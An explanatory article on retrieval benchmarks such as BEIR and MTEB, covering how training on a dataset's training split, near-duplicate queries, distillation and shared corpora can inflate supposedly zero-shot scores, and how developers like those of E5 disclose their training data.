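# Training on benchmark training splits and the claim of zero-shot retrieval evaluation

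## Retrieval benchmarks, data splits and the meaning of zero-shot

A retrieval benchmark is a group of test collections on which researchers compare search models. These models, called retrievers, rank the documents in a collection by their relevance to a query. Many retrievers are embedding models, which turn queries and documents into vectors and rank the documents by vector similarity. Rerankers improve the order of the short list that a first retriever has found. Web search depends on such models, as do chatbots that look up documents before they answer.

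People who set up search for a new collection, such as a law firm's contracts, rarely have example queries matched to the correct documents. Researchers therefore test how well a model works on material for which it had no training data, and they call this zero-shot evaluation. The standard benchmark for it is *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a set of 18 datasets. Several of these datasets also have public training data, and developers of later models have trained on that data and then reported scores on the same datasets. Whether such scores count as zero-shot depends on the definition, and at least three are in use.

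### What a retrieval dataset contains

A retrieval dataset consists of a corpus of documents, a list of queries, and relevance judgments, which are labels for which documents answer each query. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) traces this format to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Some judgments are binary, and others are graded so that a document can be partly relevant.

Nobody can judge every pair of query and document in a corpus of millions. Annotators instead judge a pool of candidates returned by existing search systems, and scoring treats every other document as irrelevant. The pools differ greatly in depth. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) reports 66,336 judgments for the 50 queries of TREC-COVID, a collection of pandemic research, and only 339 for the 300 queries of SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check. Gaps in the pool can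 substantially lower a model's score. When Thakur and colleagues judged the unjudged documents that their systems had placed in the top ten on TREC-COVID, the score of one embedding model, ANCE, rose from 0.654 to 0.735.

Dataset makers usually divide the queries and their relevance judgments into splits. Developers fit models on the training split, choose settings on the development split and report scores on the test split. All splits normally share one corpus of documents. Training on the training split therefore does not expose a model to the test queries, but it does expose the model to documents from the same corpus, the way the collection's users phrase queries and the annotators' idea of what counts as relevant.

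Most developers of embedding models use a training split for contrastive fine-tuning. They start from a pretrained language model and show it a query $q$ with a document $d^+$ that the judgments mark as relevant, the positive, alongside $K$ other documents $d_i^-$, the negatives. The model computes a similarity $s$ for each pair, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(q,d_i^-)/\tau}}$$

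where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the positive pulls ahead of the negatives. The cheapest negatives are the documents that belong to other queries in the same training batch, but most of these are on unrelated subjects and easy to tell apart. Hard negatives look relevant and carry no relevance label. Developers often find them with BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and needs no training. The embedding model DPR learned from one BM25 hard negative per query plus the rest of the batch, while ANCE's developers drew hard negatives from the model's own index and refreshed them as training went on.

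### Scoring a ranking with nDCG@10

BEIR reports one number per dataset, nDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Thakur and colleagues chose it because precision and recall ignore the order of the results, and because other common measures cannot handle graded judgments. If $rel_i$ is the relevance label of the document at rank $i$, then

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

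where IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible ranking for that query. The logarithm discounts documents that appear further down.

If a query has one relevant document and the model ranks it third, the DCG@10 is $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$. The best possible ranking puts that document first, which gives a DCG@10 of $1/\log_2 2 = 1$, so the nDCG@10 is 0.5. It would be 0.63 if the document were at rank 2, 0.29 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 11. A small change in rank near the top can therefore move the score more than a larger change further down.

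A dataset's score is the mean over its test queries, and a benchmark's score is the mean over its datasets. The 50 queries of TREC-COVID therefore together count as much as the 7,405 of HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia passages to answer. Many papers multiply the result by 100 and report it in points.

### BEIR and its protocol

Before BEIR, most work on neural retrievers trained and tested a model on the same dataset. Thakur and colleagues built BEIR to test how models perform on other datasets. They collected datasets for nine kinds of task, including question answering, fact checking, citation prediction and duplicate question detection, and ran ten systems on them. Most of the systems were trained on MS MARCO, which consists of 8.8 million web passages and real queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its 532,761 training pairs of query and passage made it the largest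 training set in the collection. The paper reports MS MARCO scores from the 6,980 queries of the development split but leaves them out of the zero-shot comparison. Its results table marks a score as in-domain if the model had trained on that dataset.

The protocol was to train on one source and test on the rest, and it changed the ranking of methods. On MS MARCO, the neural system SPARTA scored 0.351 against BM25's 0.228. Across the 18 other datasets, it scored 20.3% below BM25 on average. Only three of the nine neural systems beat BM25 on that average, and the best, a reranker, did so by 11%. Thakur and colleagues concluded that in-domain performance is a poor guide to performance on other data.

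The protocol was a convention. Nothing stopped later developers from training on the benchmark's other datasets, and eight of the 19, MS MARCO included, come with training data in BEIR's own release:

| Dataset | Task | Training pairs | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web passages for Bing queries | 532,761 | 6,980 (development split) |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia passages for multi-step questions | 170,000 | 7,405 |
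| FEVER | Wikipedia evidence for checking claims | 140,085 | 6,666 |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Wikipedia passages for Google queries | 132,803 | 3,452 |
| NFCorpus | Medical papers for queries about nutrition | 110,575 | 323 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical papers for expert questions | 32,916 | 500 |
| FiQA-2018 | Answers to questions about finance | 14,166 | 648 |
| SciFact | Research abstracts for checking scientific claims | 920 | 300 |

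The counts are of query-document pairs, and one query can have many relevant documents. In *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) count 5,500 training queries for FiQA, 3,742 for BioASQ and 809 for SciFact.

The release lists no training pairs for the other eleven: TREC-COVID, Signal-1M, TREC-NEWS, Robust04, ArguAna, Touché-2020, CQADupStack, Quora, DBPedia, SCIDOCS and Climate-FEVER. Some of these datasets still have data outside their test sets. Thakur and colleagues divided the 404,290 question pairs published by the question-and-answer site Quora into about 85% for training, 5% for development and 10% for testing. For ArguAna and CQADupStack they used the original test splits, so those datasets also have other portions.

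BEIR drew its 648 FiQA test queries at random from FiQA's original training split, and took its SciFact and HotpotQA test queries from the original development splits. A developer who trains on FiQA's original training file, rather than BEIR's version, will therefore unintentionally train on BEIR's test queries.

### From BEIR to the MTEB leaderboard

BEIR at first had no reliable ranking. Its creators kept results in a Google spreadsheet that fell into disuse, and papers reported averages over different subsets of 11 to 15 datasets. Kamalloo and colleagues built an official leaderboard in 2023 to fix this. By then the scores were already available through another benchmark, in a form that was easier to compare.

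That benchmark was MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues presented in *MTEB* (2022). It tests embedding models on eight kinds of task, including retrieval, for which it reuses BEIR's datasets, evaluation method and main metric. MTEB's *Available Benchmarks*, the project's official list of tasks, lists 15 retrieval datasets in the original English version. This version leaves out BEIR's BioASQ, Signal-1M, TREC-NEWS and Robust04, and its retrieval average includes MS MARCO, which BEIR had set aside as training material. Seven of the 15 datasets had a training split in BEIR's release, compared with seven of BEIR's 18.

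The MTEB paper acknowledges that some models had trained on parts of the benchmark. Two small models did far better than bigger ones on a reranking task built from scientific papers, probably because parts of the task were in their training data. Checking every model at that scale seemed too hard, so the paper ignores such overlap, on the expectation that it has no significant effect on an average over enough datasets. This argument works if a model has trained on one or two datasets out of many, but it is weaker for the retrieval average, where seven of the 15 datasets have training splits. A model that gained five points on each of those seven would gain 2.3 points on the average, more than the 1.8 points that separated the best retrieval model from the runner-up in MTEB's first results.

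A public leaderboard accompanied the paper. Hugging Face, which hosts it, explained in its launch post, *MTEB*, that developers could enter a model simply by adding their results to the model's description page. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that businesses came to use the leaderboard to choose models. A higher average score therefore had commercial value, and training on the benchmarks' training splits was a legitimate and direct way to raise it.

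The maintainers eventually responded with a second English version. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a zero-shot benchmark that excludes MS MARCO and NQ because developers often fine-tune on them. But its ten retrieval tasks still include FEVER, FiQA and HotpotQA, which all have training splits.

### Three meanings of zero-shot

In the strictest usage, a zero-shot model has been trained on no labelled retrieval data. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) uses the term for embeddings taken directly from a language model, and treats fine-tuned models as a separate setting. One version of Contriever, an embedding model that Izacard, Caron and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), is also zero-shot in this sense. It learned from unlabelled text, with two passages cut from the same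 document serving as query and positive. It beat BM25 on 11 of 15 BEIR datasets by recall@100, the share of relevant documents among the first hundred results. A model can be zero-shot in this sense and may still have seen a benchmark's documents in training. Half of Contriever's training batches came from Wikipedia, and NQ, HotpotQA and FEVER all search Wikipedia.

Retrieval researchers more often use "zero-shot" to mean that a model has not been trained on data from the dataset being tested, whatever else it has learned from. Ren and colleagues define zero-shot retrieval this way, with labelled data from the target domain used only for testing, and note that the definition is looser than the one in general machine learning. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) also separates source data for training from target data for testing. *It's All Relative!*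 (2023), which describes a way to make a language model write training queries, applies the definition strictly. Its prompts contain ten examples from MS MARCO, and it treats an earlier method's use of eight examples from each target task as a departure from the zero-shot assumption. Yet the same paper fine-tunes a comparison model on six million MS MARCO examples and presents this as a way to improve zero-shot performance, since the definition restricts where the labels come from, not how many are used.

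Whether an evaluation is zero-shot is less clear when a developer uses a dataset's documents without its labels. GenQ, one of BEIR's ten systems, generates artificial queries for the documents of each target dataset and trains a separate model on them. Thakur and colleagues call this unsupervised domain adaptation and do not mark the results as in-domain, although each model was trained on queries generated from the collection it searches. On ArguAna, the extra training raised the score from 0.429 to 0.493.

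In the loosest sense, an evaluation is zero-shot if the model wasn't trained on the test queries or their relevance judgments. Hardly anyone states this as a definition, but developers implicitly use it when they train on a dataset's training split and still report the test score as zero-shot.

DPR, one of the systems in BEIR's first comparison, shows how readings of "zero-shot" differ. It was trained on four question-answering datasets, and one of them, NQ, is also in BEIR. It scored 0.474 on NQ and 0.112 on FiQA, a BEIR dataset it was not trained on.

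| Result | No labelled retrieval data | No data from this dataset | No test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised Contriever on any BEIR dataset | Zero-shot | Zero-shot | Zero-shot |
| DPR on FiQA (0.112) | Not zero-shot | Zero-shot | Zero-shot |
| DPR on NQ (0.474) | Not zero-shot | Not zero-shot | Zero-shot |

The last cell assumes that none of BEIR's NQ test queries were among DPR's training questions. Thakur and colleagues marked the NQ score as in-domain, which is consistent with the middle column. From here on, "zero-shot" on its own is used as in that column, to mean that no split of the dataset was used in training.

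### Training-split exposure and test leakage

The last two columns of the table correspond to two kinds of contact with a benchmark. Training-split exposure means that a developer used a benchmark dataset's training split, or data derived from it, to build a model that was later scored on that dataset. Test leakage means that the training data contained test queries, close copies of them, or their relevance judgments.

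Leakage spoils a score under any definition, because a model can then repeat answers it has memorised. Exposure alone is ordinary supervised learning, which is what dataset makers publish training splits for. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction for language models in general, calling fine-tuning on the training split "not contamination" and fine-tuning on the test split "cheating". An in-domain score is a valid measure of how well a model searches a collection for which labelled examples exist, but it is wrong to call that score zero-shot.

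Writers on retrieval benchmarks now treat exposure to related training data as a separate problem from leakage. Chung and colleagues distinguish traditional leakage from the subtler problem in MTEB, where models train on data from the same source as the test. They responded with a "zero-shot score", which is the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model is not known to have trained on, not a measure of retrieval quality. Tateno likewise argues that most models have used training splits but not test labels, which is not strictly leakage but still gives them an indirect advantage.

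### What a zero-shot result should predict

A model's average zero-shot score on BEIR's varied, unfamiliar datasets is meant to estimate how well it will search a collection that its developer has never seen and for which the user has no labels. Users need this estimate more than they need the result on a particular dataset, since few of them will ever search the 57,638 finance posts in FiQA. MTEB's maintainers give the same reason for their second English version, which should offer users "a more realistic expectation of models' generalization performance".

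BEIR's first results show that an in-domain score can be a misleading forecast of performance on other datasets. On NQ, the one dataset in the comparison that DPR had trained on, DPR scored 0.474 and TAS-B, an embedding model trained on MS MARCO, scored 0.463. Someone choosing by that result alone would have picked DPR, but TAS-B scored higher on all 17 of the other datasets, including FiQA, where it led by 0.300 to 0.112. The two models also differ in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having trained on NQ.

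A result can also meet the definition of zero-shot and still be too optimistic if the training source closely resembles the test set. Kamalloo and colleagues scored four models trained on MS MARCO, none of which had used NQ's training split, and all four beat BM25 by a wide margin on NQ (0.425 to 0.544 against 0.329). Earlier work had found that, of all BEIR's datasets, NQ gives scores that correlate most closely with those of a TREC evaluation tied to MS MARCO. Kamalloo and colleagues therefore suspect that the gains on NQ are partly an artifact of the data and not a sign that the models would do as well in an unfamiliar domain.

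## How training on one split raises the score on another

A training split shares its documents, query style and notion of relevance with the test split, and a model can learn from all three. Some of what it learns improves its search in general, while the rest helps only on that dataset.

The contrastive loss shows how this happens. Let $p^+$ be the fraction inside the logarithm, which is the probability that the model gives to the positive, and let $p_i$ be the corresponding fraction for the negative $d_i^-$. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the similarity scores are

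$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(q,d^+)} = -\frac{1-p^+}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s(q,d_i^-)} = \frac{p_i}{\tau}$$

Training moves the scores against these derivatives. Each step raises the positive's score, especially if the model had ranked it poorly, and lowers the negatives' scores, most of all for those the model had ranked high. Training makes these changes by adjusting weights that the model uses for all text, so the scores of similar queries and documents shift as well.

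### Documents that the model has already ranked

*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang et al., 2025) quotes a HotpotQA training question that asks when the world's premier professional ice hockey league began. One of the question's positives is the Wikipedia article on the National Hockey League. Training moves the article's vector towards the vectors of questions about top hockey leagues. If a test question asks how many teams play in that league, the same article contains the answer, and its vector is already fairly close to the question's. An embedding model computes a document's vector independently of the query, so any later question about the article can benefit.

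The test queries of TREC's Deep Learning track use the same passage collection as MS MARCO's training queries. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* that 79% of the 2019 test queries and 76% of the 2020 test queries had at least one relevant passage that was also a positive for a training query. The shares were 26% and 31% when they counted only passages that the judges had graded perfectly relevant. The passages average 56 words, so two queries that share one are probably about nearly the same thing. A shared positive would be weaker evidence of this in a collection of long documents.

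Documents used as negatives in training matter too. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, trained rerankers with and without queries that closely matched the test queries, and compared where the training documents ended up in the test rankings. For monoT5, their strongest model, the relevant documents rose by only about 0.3 ranks while the non-relevant ones fell by about 2, so most of the memorisation consisted of learning which documents to rank lower.

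Training on a dataset's documents can raise a model's score even without the dataset's own queries, though exposure to the documents is not enough by itself. In *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the embedding model BGE on artificial queries written for each collection. BGE's score rose from 40.6 to 44.3 points on FiQA and from 78.1 to 82.2 on TREC-COVID. These gains depended on a second model that graded the documents for each query. With the contrastive loss alone, both scores fell slightly.

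### Test queries that nearly repeat training queries

One of the 2020 Deep Learning test queries is "average wedding dress alteration cost", and MS MARCO's training split contains "average cost for wedding dress alterations". The two queries have almost the same vector, so a model that learned to rank the right passage first for one will probably do the same for the other. Zhan and colleagues list several such pairs, some of which differ only in a word like "your" or "my".

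Near-duplicates of test items are test leakage even when they are in the official training split, so a developer who never opens the test file can still train on leaked material. In question answering, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that about 30% of test questions overlapped with training questions. An untrained word-matching program answered about 20% of the test questions correctly by finding the most similar training question and returning its answer.

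Memorisation may help only when a test query is very close to a training query. In *Are We There Yet?* (2022), a dense retriever (an embedding model used for search) learned from only 10% of the clusters of similar queries in the training data. It did far better on those training queries than models trained on all the data, but worse on test queries from the same clusters.

The effect also varies with the type of model. When Zhan and colleagues replaced training queries that resembled the test queries with dissimilar ones, an embedding model lost 11 to 14% of its nDCG@10, while a reranker lost at most 5%. According to them, the reranker lost less because it reads the query and document together, which lets it compare individual terms even when the query is new to it.

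A repeated query helps less if the relevant documents have changed. Robust04, a BEIR dataset of news articles from 1989 to 1996, includes the query "lyme disease", and web users have typed many versions of it since. Fröbe and colleagues found that training on such versions often failed to improve scores on Robust04, but helped more on newer newspaper collections. They suggest the reason is the age gap between the documents.

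### Query style and the meaning of relevance

A FEVER query is a claim, such as "Charles, Prince of Wales is patron of numerous other organizations." The labelled evidence for this claim is the Wikipedia article on Charles. A page about a charity he founded is also relevant, but it isn't labelled. A model trained on FEVER learns to treat a statement as a request for evidence and to rank the article on the claim's subject highly.

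ArguAna has a stranger rule, under which each query is an argument, averaging 193 words, and the relevant document is a counterargument. If the query argues for school uniforms, the correct answer is a passage that argues against them. A model that ranks by similarity will tend to put first a passage that also argues for uniforms, because it is close to the query in wording and meaning. A model can learn the rule from ArguAna's other portions, but is unlikely to learn it from web search data.

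Tamber and colleagues report scores that show how much the rule matters. They had two rerankers reorder the documents that BGE had retrieved for ArguAna. BGE's order scored 63.6 points. RankT5-3B, trained only on MS MARCO and NQ, lowered the score to 34.9. A reranker built on Google's Gemma model and trained on data that included ArguAna raised it to 87.8. A general difference in quality does not explain this gap, since RankT5-3B scored higher on TREC-COVID, 85.7 to 81.8.

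Other datasets also differ from ordinary search. Zhan and colleagues trained 48 embedding models on MS MARCO data and compared their scores on TREC's Deep Learning queries with their scores on BEIR. For the 24 models trained on queries unlike the Deep Learning ones, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.94 for NQ and 0.84 for TREC-COVID, but −0.18 for FEVER and −0.41 for Touché-2020, where the task is also to retrieve arguments. They suspect that the cause is different definitions of relevance. On such datasets, skill at web search is a poor predictor of the score, so a model may have more to gain from the dataset's own training data.

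Stronger models may depend less on familiar tasks. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, Killingback and Zamani (2025) found that the weaker models in their comparison struggled on tasks far from the usual training datasets, such as finding mathematical theorems or computer code. When a model needs examples, it may not need many. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) introduced DPR, which needed only 1,000 training examples to beat BM25 on passage retrieval. FiQA's training split has far more than that.

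### Gaps and habits in the labels

The hockey question also has a labelling problem. Another of its positives is an article on a Minnesota Wild season, which gives 1997, the year that team was founded. An article on the league's early history gives the correct year, 1917, but it had no label and served as a negative. The loss therefore rewards the model for ranking the article with the wrong year above the one that answers the question.

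Such false negatives are common. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues used one language model to screen the negatives in seven training datasets and a stronger one, GPT-4o, to check the passages the first had flagged. They found at least one relevant "negative" in more than half of the training examples from MS MARCO, about a third of those from NQ and FiQA, and 12% of those from FEVER. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed only moderately with human assessors and some of the passages it flagged were irrelevant.

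*ARHN* (2026), which proposes another way to relabel negatives, explains that false negatives push a model's vectors away from relevant content and make retrieval worse. But they may hurt the score on the same dataset's test split less, or even raise it. The test labels miss similar documents, so a model that has learned which relevant documents annotators tend to miss can rank them low without lowering its score.

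If so, correcting the training labels should help mainly on other datasets. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues' results support this for E5, a small model, but not for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. After they relabelled the false negatives, E5's mean score rose from 0.425 to 0.445 on seven BEIR datasets that it had not trained on, but fell from 0.670 to 0.667 on the five whose own data was in the training mix (NQ, HotpotQA, FiQA, ArguAna and FEVER). Qwen2.5-7B improved on both groups, by 1.3 and 1.6 points.

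A new edition of MS MARCO provides a clearer case. Its makers enlarged the collection to about 12 million web documents but kept the old labels, so only the 2.7 million documents from the first edition could count as relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra et al., 2025) checked whether systems had learned to prefer those older documents. Random selection would fill 22.5% of the top ten with them, but in some systems the share was about 72%. These systems scored highest on the old labels but not on new judgments by assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, who could mark any document as relevant.

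### Synthetic queries and distillation

A model can also pick up a dataset's peculiarities even if its developer never uses the training split directly, for example through synthetic queries. The Promptagator method prompts a language model with a few examples from the target task and has it write more queries. If the examples are questions and answers from FiQA, the language model will write finance questions in the same style, and a retriever trained on them can learn FiQA's conventions. Tamber and colleagues avoided this by asking the language model for questions, claims, titles and keywords without showing it any queries from the evaluation datasets.

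Synthetic sets can even contain test queries. About 9% of NQ's test questions appear word for word in PAQ, a large collection of machine-generated questions designed to overlap with NQ. *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) concludes that simple memorisation was not why pretraining on PAQ improved retrieval, because the questions on which the model improved were often worded quite differently from their nearest matches in PAQ.

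Distillation is another indirect route. A slow, accurate teacher model scores documents for many queries, and a smaller, faster student model learns from those scores. Some methods train the student to match the differences between the teacher's scores, and others train it to match only the teacher's ranking of the documents. If the teacher was trained on a benchmark, its scores can reflect that training even when the queries come from somewhere else.

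*Training on the Test Model* (Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney, 2024) compared pairs of teacher models that differed only in whether their training data included a test collection's queries and judgments. The leaked examples made up less than 0.1% of the data, and the student rerankers were never trained on them. On TREC-COVID, students scored between 0.604 and 0.610 with the clean teacher and between 0.657 and 0.718 with the contaminated one. The largest gain came from the method that copies only the teacher's ordering of documents, which developers often have to use with commercial models because these may not reveal their scores. Gains were under two points on the 2019 Deep Learning queries, and there was no consistent gain on the 2020 queries.

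Some of the improvement had nothing to do with memorising TREC-COVID. For one of the three methods, Kalal and colleagues also tried teachers contaminated with other collections:

| Test data that the teacher had seen | Student's nDCG@10 on TREC-COVID |
|---|---|
| None | 0.606 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.612 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.623 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.657 |

Training on carefully judged examples from another collection raised the score by up to 1.7 points, and training on TREC-COVID's own examples added at least 3.4 more. But mean average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account, fell from 0.161 to 0.084. Kalal and colleagues see this drop as a possible sign of overfitting.

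The experiment is a deliberate worst case, because the teacher had seen test judgments. A teacher trained only on a training split would presumably pass on less, mainly the dataset's conventions and labelling habits. Tamber and colleagues chose RankT5-3B as the teacher for their dataset-specific experiments to limit this risk, because its narrow training data did not overlap with most of their test sets.

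### Inherited weights and translated datasets

Most developers start from a model that someone else has trained. A company that fine-tunes a published embedding model on legal contracts inherits whatever that model learned from FiQA, even if its own data contains no finance questions. Merging two models has a similar effect because it combines their weights, for example as $\theta = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$. If model A was trained on FEVER, the merged model may keep part of model A's advantage on FEVER.

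Later training can also reduce that advantage. When Tamber and colleagues fine-tuned three embedding models on synthetic queries for FEVER's own collection, the models' FEVER scores fell by 5 to 10 points. The base model may also have been trained on benchmark data before any fine-tuning. Tateno points out that pretraining collections now cover so much of the web that they can include test queries and documents.

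Machine-translated versions of several BEIR datasets exist. Multilingual embedding models give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so training on a Polish translation of a FiQA question and its answer also moves the vectors of the English originals. The more closely the model aligns the two languages, the larger the gain in English should be. If the translated training data came from the test split, the test data has leaked, and a search for matching English text will not find it.

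### Datasets that share a corpus

Five of BEIR's datasets use documents from Wikipedia: NQ, HotpotQA, DBPedia, FEVER and Climate-FEVER. A developer who trains on any one of them trains on documents from the same source as the other four. FEVER and Climate-FEVER are the closest pair. The task in both is to retrieve evidence about a claim, and Thakur and colleagues list 5,416,568 documents for FEVER and 5,416,593 for Climate-FEVER.

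BEIR supplies no training data for Climate-FEVER, so a model trained on FEVER still counts as zero-shot there. Such a model may still have an advantage. Tamber and colleagues compared two rerankers on Climate-FEVER. The Gemma reranker, which had trained on FEVER, scored 45.2, and RankT5-3B, which had not, scored 27.3. The rerankers differ in other ways, so training on FEVER may not explain the whole gap. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues cautiously exclude Climate-FEVER, DBPedia and SciFact from their unseen datasets, although none of the three was in their final training mix.

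Datasets outside BEIR can have the same effect. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) uses six common question-answering datasets, all of which take their passages from Wikipedia. DPR's developers used two of them, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, to test how well a model trained on NQ handles other datasets. The questions in that test were new, but the documents still came from Wikipedia. The difference matters because *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that dense retrievers do poorly on questions about rare people, places and things. Tamber and colleagues similarly warn that training on PubMedQA might help a model on SciFact and SCIDOCS, since they regard all three as drawing on the medical database PubMed.

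### Choosing a model by its benchmark score

Developers train many versions of a model and release one. If they choose the version with the highest BEIR score, they have used the test splits without training on them. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest score will on average be about 0.8 points above the versions' true level, because the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

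The choice of training data can introduce the same bias. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues removed one dataset at a time from a collection of 15, fine-tuned E5 on the rest and compared BEIR scores. They used these results to help choose seven datasets to keep, and the average score over 14 BEIR datasets rose from 0.519 to 0.529. Much of that gain may come from better data, but they used the same test sets to choose the datasets and to measure the gain. Tamber and colleagues avoided this for most of their datasets by tuning their settings on the Deep Learning queries and applying them unchanged everywhere else.

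### Which gains carry over to a new collection

Suppose a bank wants to search an archive of its customers' questions and its advisers' answers, and picks a model because of its high score on FiQA. If the developer trained on FiQA's training split, only some of what the model learned will be useful to the bank:

| Source of the higher FiQA score | Use on the bank's archive |
|---|---|
| Financial vocabulary and the way people ask about money | Mostly carries over |
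| FiQA's idea of a relevant answer | Carries over if the bank's users want the same kind of answer |
| Familiarity with particular FiQA posts | Little or none, because the archive has other documents |
| Training queries that nearly repeat test queries | Helps only if customers ask the same things and the archive has similar answers |
| Habits and gaps in FiQA's labels | None, and may do harm |
| Lucky choice among versions of the model | None |

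Memorised queries can be useful in a working search engine. Fröbe and colleagues note that people repeat queries, and a system that has memorised good results can return them. This helps only if the system searches the documents it has memorised, and the bank's archive doesn't contain those documents.

Zhan and colleagues offer some evidence that scores on familiar queries, which reflect both search skill and familiarity, predict performance on new material less well than scores on unfamiliar queries do. When their models had trained on queries similar to the Deep Learning test queries, the rank correlation between the models' scores on that test and on TREC-COVID was 0.54. When the training queries were dissimilar, it was 0.84. Most of the other BEIR datasets showed similar differences.

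### From a few datasets to the average

A benchmark's average spreads the gain from each exposed dataset over all of them. If training on a dataset's training split adds $g_i$ points on dataset $i$, the mean over $N$ datasets rises by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

If a model gains eight points on each of four of MTEB's original 15 retrieval datasets and nothing on the other eleven, its mean score rises by $32/15 \approx 2.1$ points. A gain of that size can change a model's rank. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that the MTEB leaderboard lists more than 400 models with marginal differences between them, and suggests that either the benchmark has become too easy or models have overfitted to it.

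In a comparison of small embedding models that Tamber and colleagues published in 2025, three leading models, GTE, Arctic and BGE, averaged 51.5, 50.6 and 49.9 over ten BEIR datasets. An advantage of 2.1 points would move BGE from third of these to first if the other two did not have it too. If all three had trained on the same datasets, their averages would all be higher and the order might not change.

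Datasets that share a corpus make the average even more sensitive, because the same training data can raise several scores at once. GTE's lead in this comparison depends on FEVER and Climate-FEVER. Without them, Arctic leads with 48.2, followed by GTE with 47.9 and BGE with 47.7.

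## What developers disclose about their training data

Whether two models have the same head start on a benchmark depends on their training data. The main evidence of what a model was trained on is the paper that introduces it or its model card, the description page that accompanies a released model. A developer who lists FEVER's training split in either has little reason to make it up, since the disclosure makes the model's FEVER score less impressive. Leaving the split out is weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because papers often shorten their lists of training datasets and some companies publish none.

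### E5 and the in-domain label

E5, an embedding model that Microsoft released in December 2022, is an early example of clearly labelled scores. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training. The first used about 270 million text pairs from the web, without relevance labels. The second used three labelled datasets: MS MARCO, NQ and a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MS MARCO and NQ are also in BEIR, so the paper calls the scores on them "in-domain results" and the scores on the other 13 BEIR datasets "zero-shot transfer results".

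The paper prints a score for every dataset before and after the second stage, so readers can average the two groups separately. For the middle-sized E5, the averages are:

| BEIR datasets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO and NQ | 32.5 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| The other 13 | 44.5 | 48.3 | 3.8 |

The gap between the two gains does not measure exposure alone, because E5 started from lower scores on MS MARCO and NQ and had more room to improve there. Including the in-domain scores raises the BEIR average only from 48.3 to 48.7.

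E5's label is based only on its labelled data. The web pairs included questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, each matched to an upvoted answer. FiQA's documents are StackExchange posts about investment, so the first stage of training may have included some of FiQA's own questions and answers, even ones from its test split. Before any fine-tuning, E5 scored 40.0 on FiQA and BM25 scored 23.6, E5's largest lead over BM25 on any of the 15 datasets. Fine-tuning then lowered E5's score to 36.4. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to a lack of variety in the fine-tuning data. The pattern would also fit a model that had seen FiQA's data and forgotten some of it, but it doesn't prove this, since a model trained on millions of questions and answers should be good at FiQA's task anyway.

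### Longer lists in the Mistral-based models

By early 2024, developers were turning large language models into embedding models and fine-tuning them on more of the benchmark's datasets. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced E5-mistral, which was built on the language model Mistral-7B. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), a review of the best methods on MTEB, presents E5-mistral as representative of this approach. The model was trained on 13 public datasets and on synthetic examples written by OpenAI's GPT models. Five of the public datasets (MS MARCO, NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER and Quora) are among the 15 in MTEB's original retrieval average.

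The paper's appendix is unusually precise about sampling rates, such as half of MS MARCO's passage data and a tenth of Quora's. It also states that the developers used only the training set of each dataset. For Quora, this doesn't rule out overlap with BEIR's test questions, because BEIR made its own split and a training file from another source can contain them. However, the developers searched their training data for test material and reported no substantial contamination.

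The results section does not label any datasets as in-domain, whereas the E5 paper did. HotpotQA and FEVER, which the model trained on, count towards the retrieval average of 56.9 in the same way as datasets it had not trained on. The developers also trained on MIRACL, a multilingual retrieval dataset, and then used its development split to assess how well the model searched in other languages. For a fair comparison with earlier work, they also reported a version trained only on the synthetic examples and labelled data from MS MARCO, which averaged 52.2 on retrieval. Of the main results, this is the closest to BEIR's original protocol.

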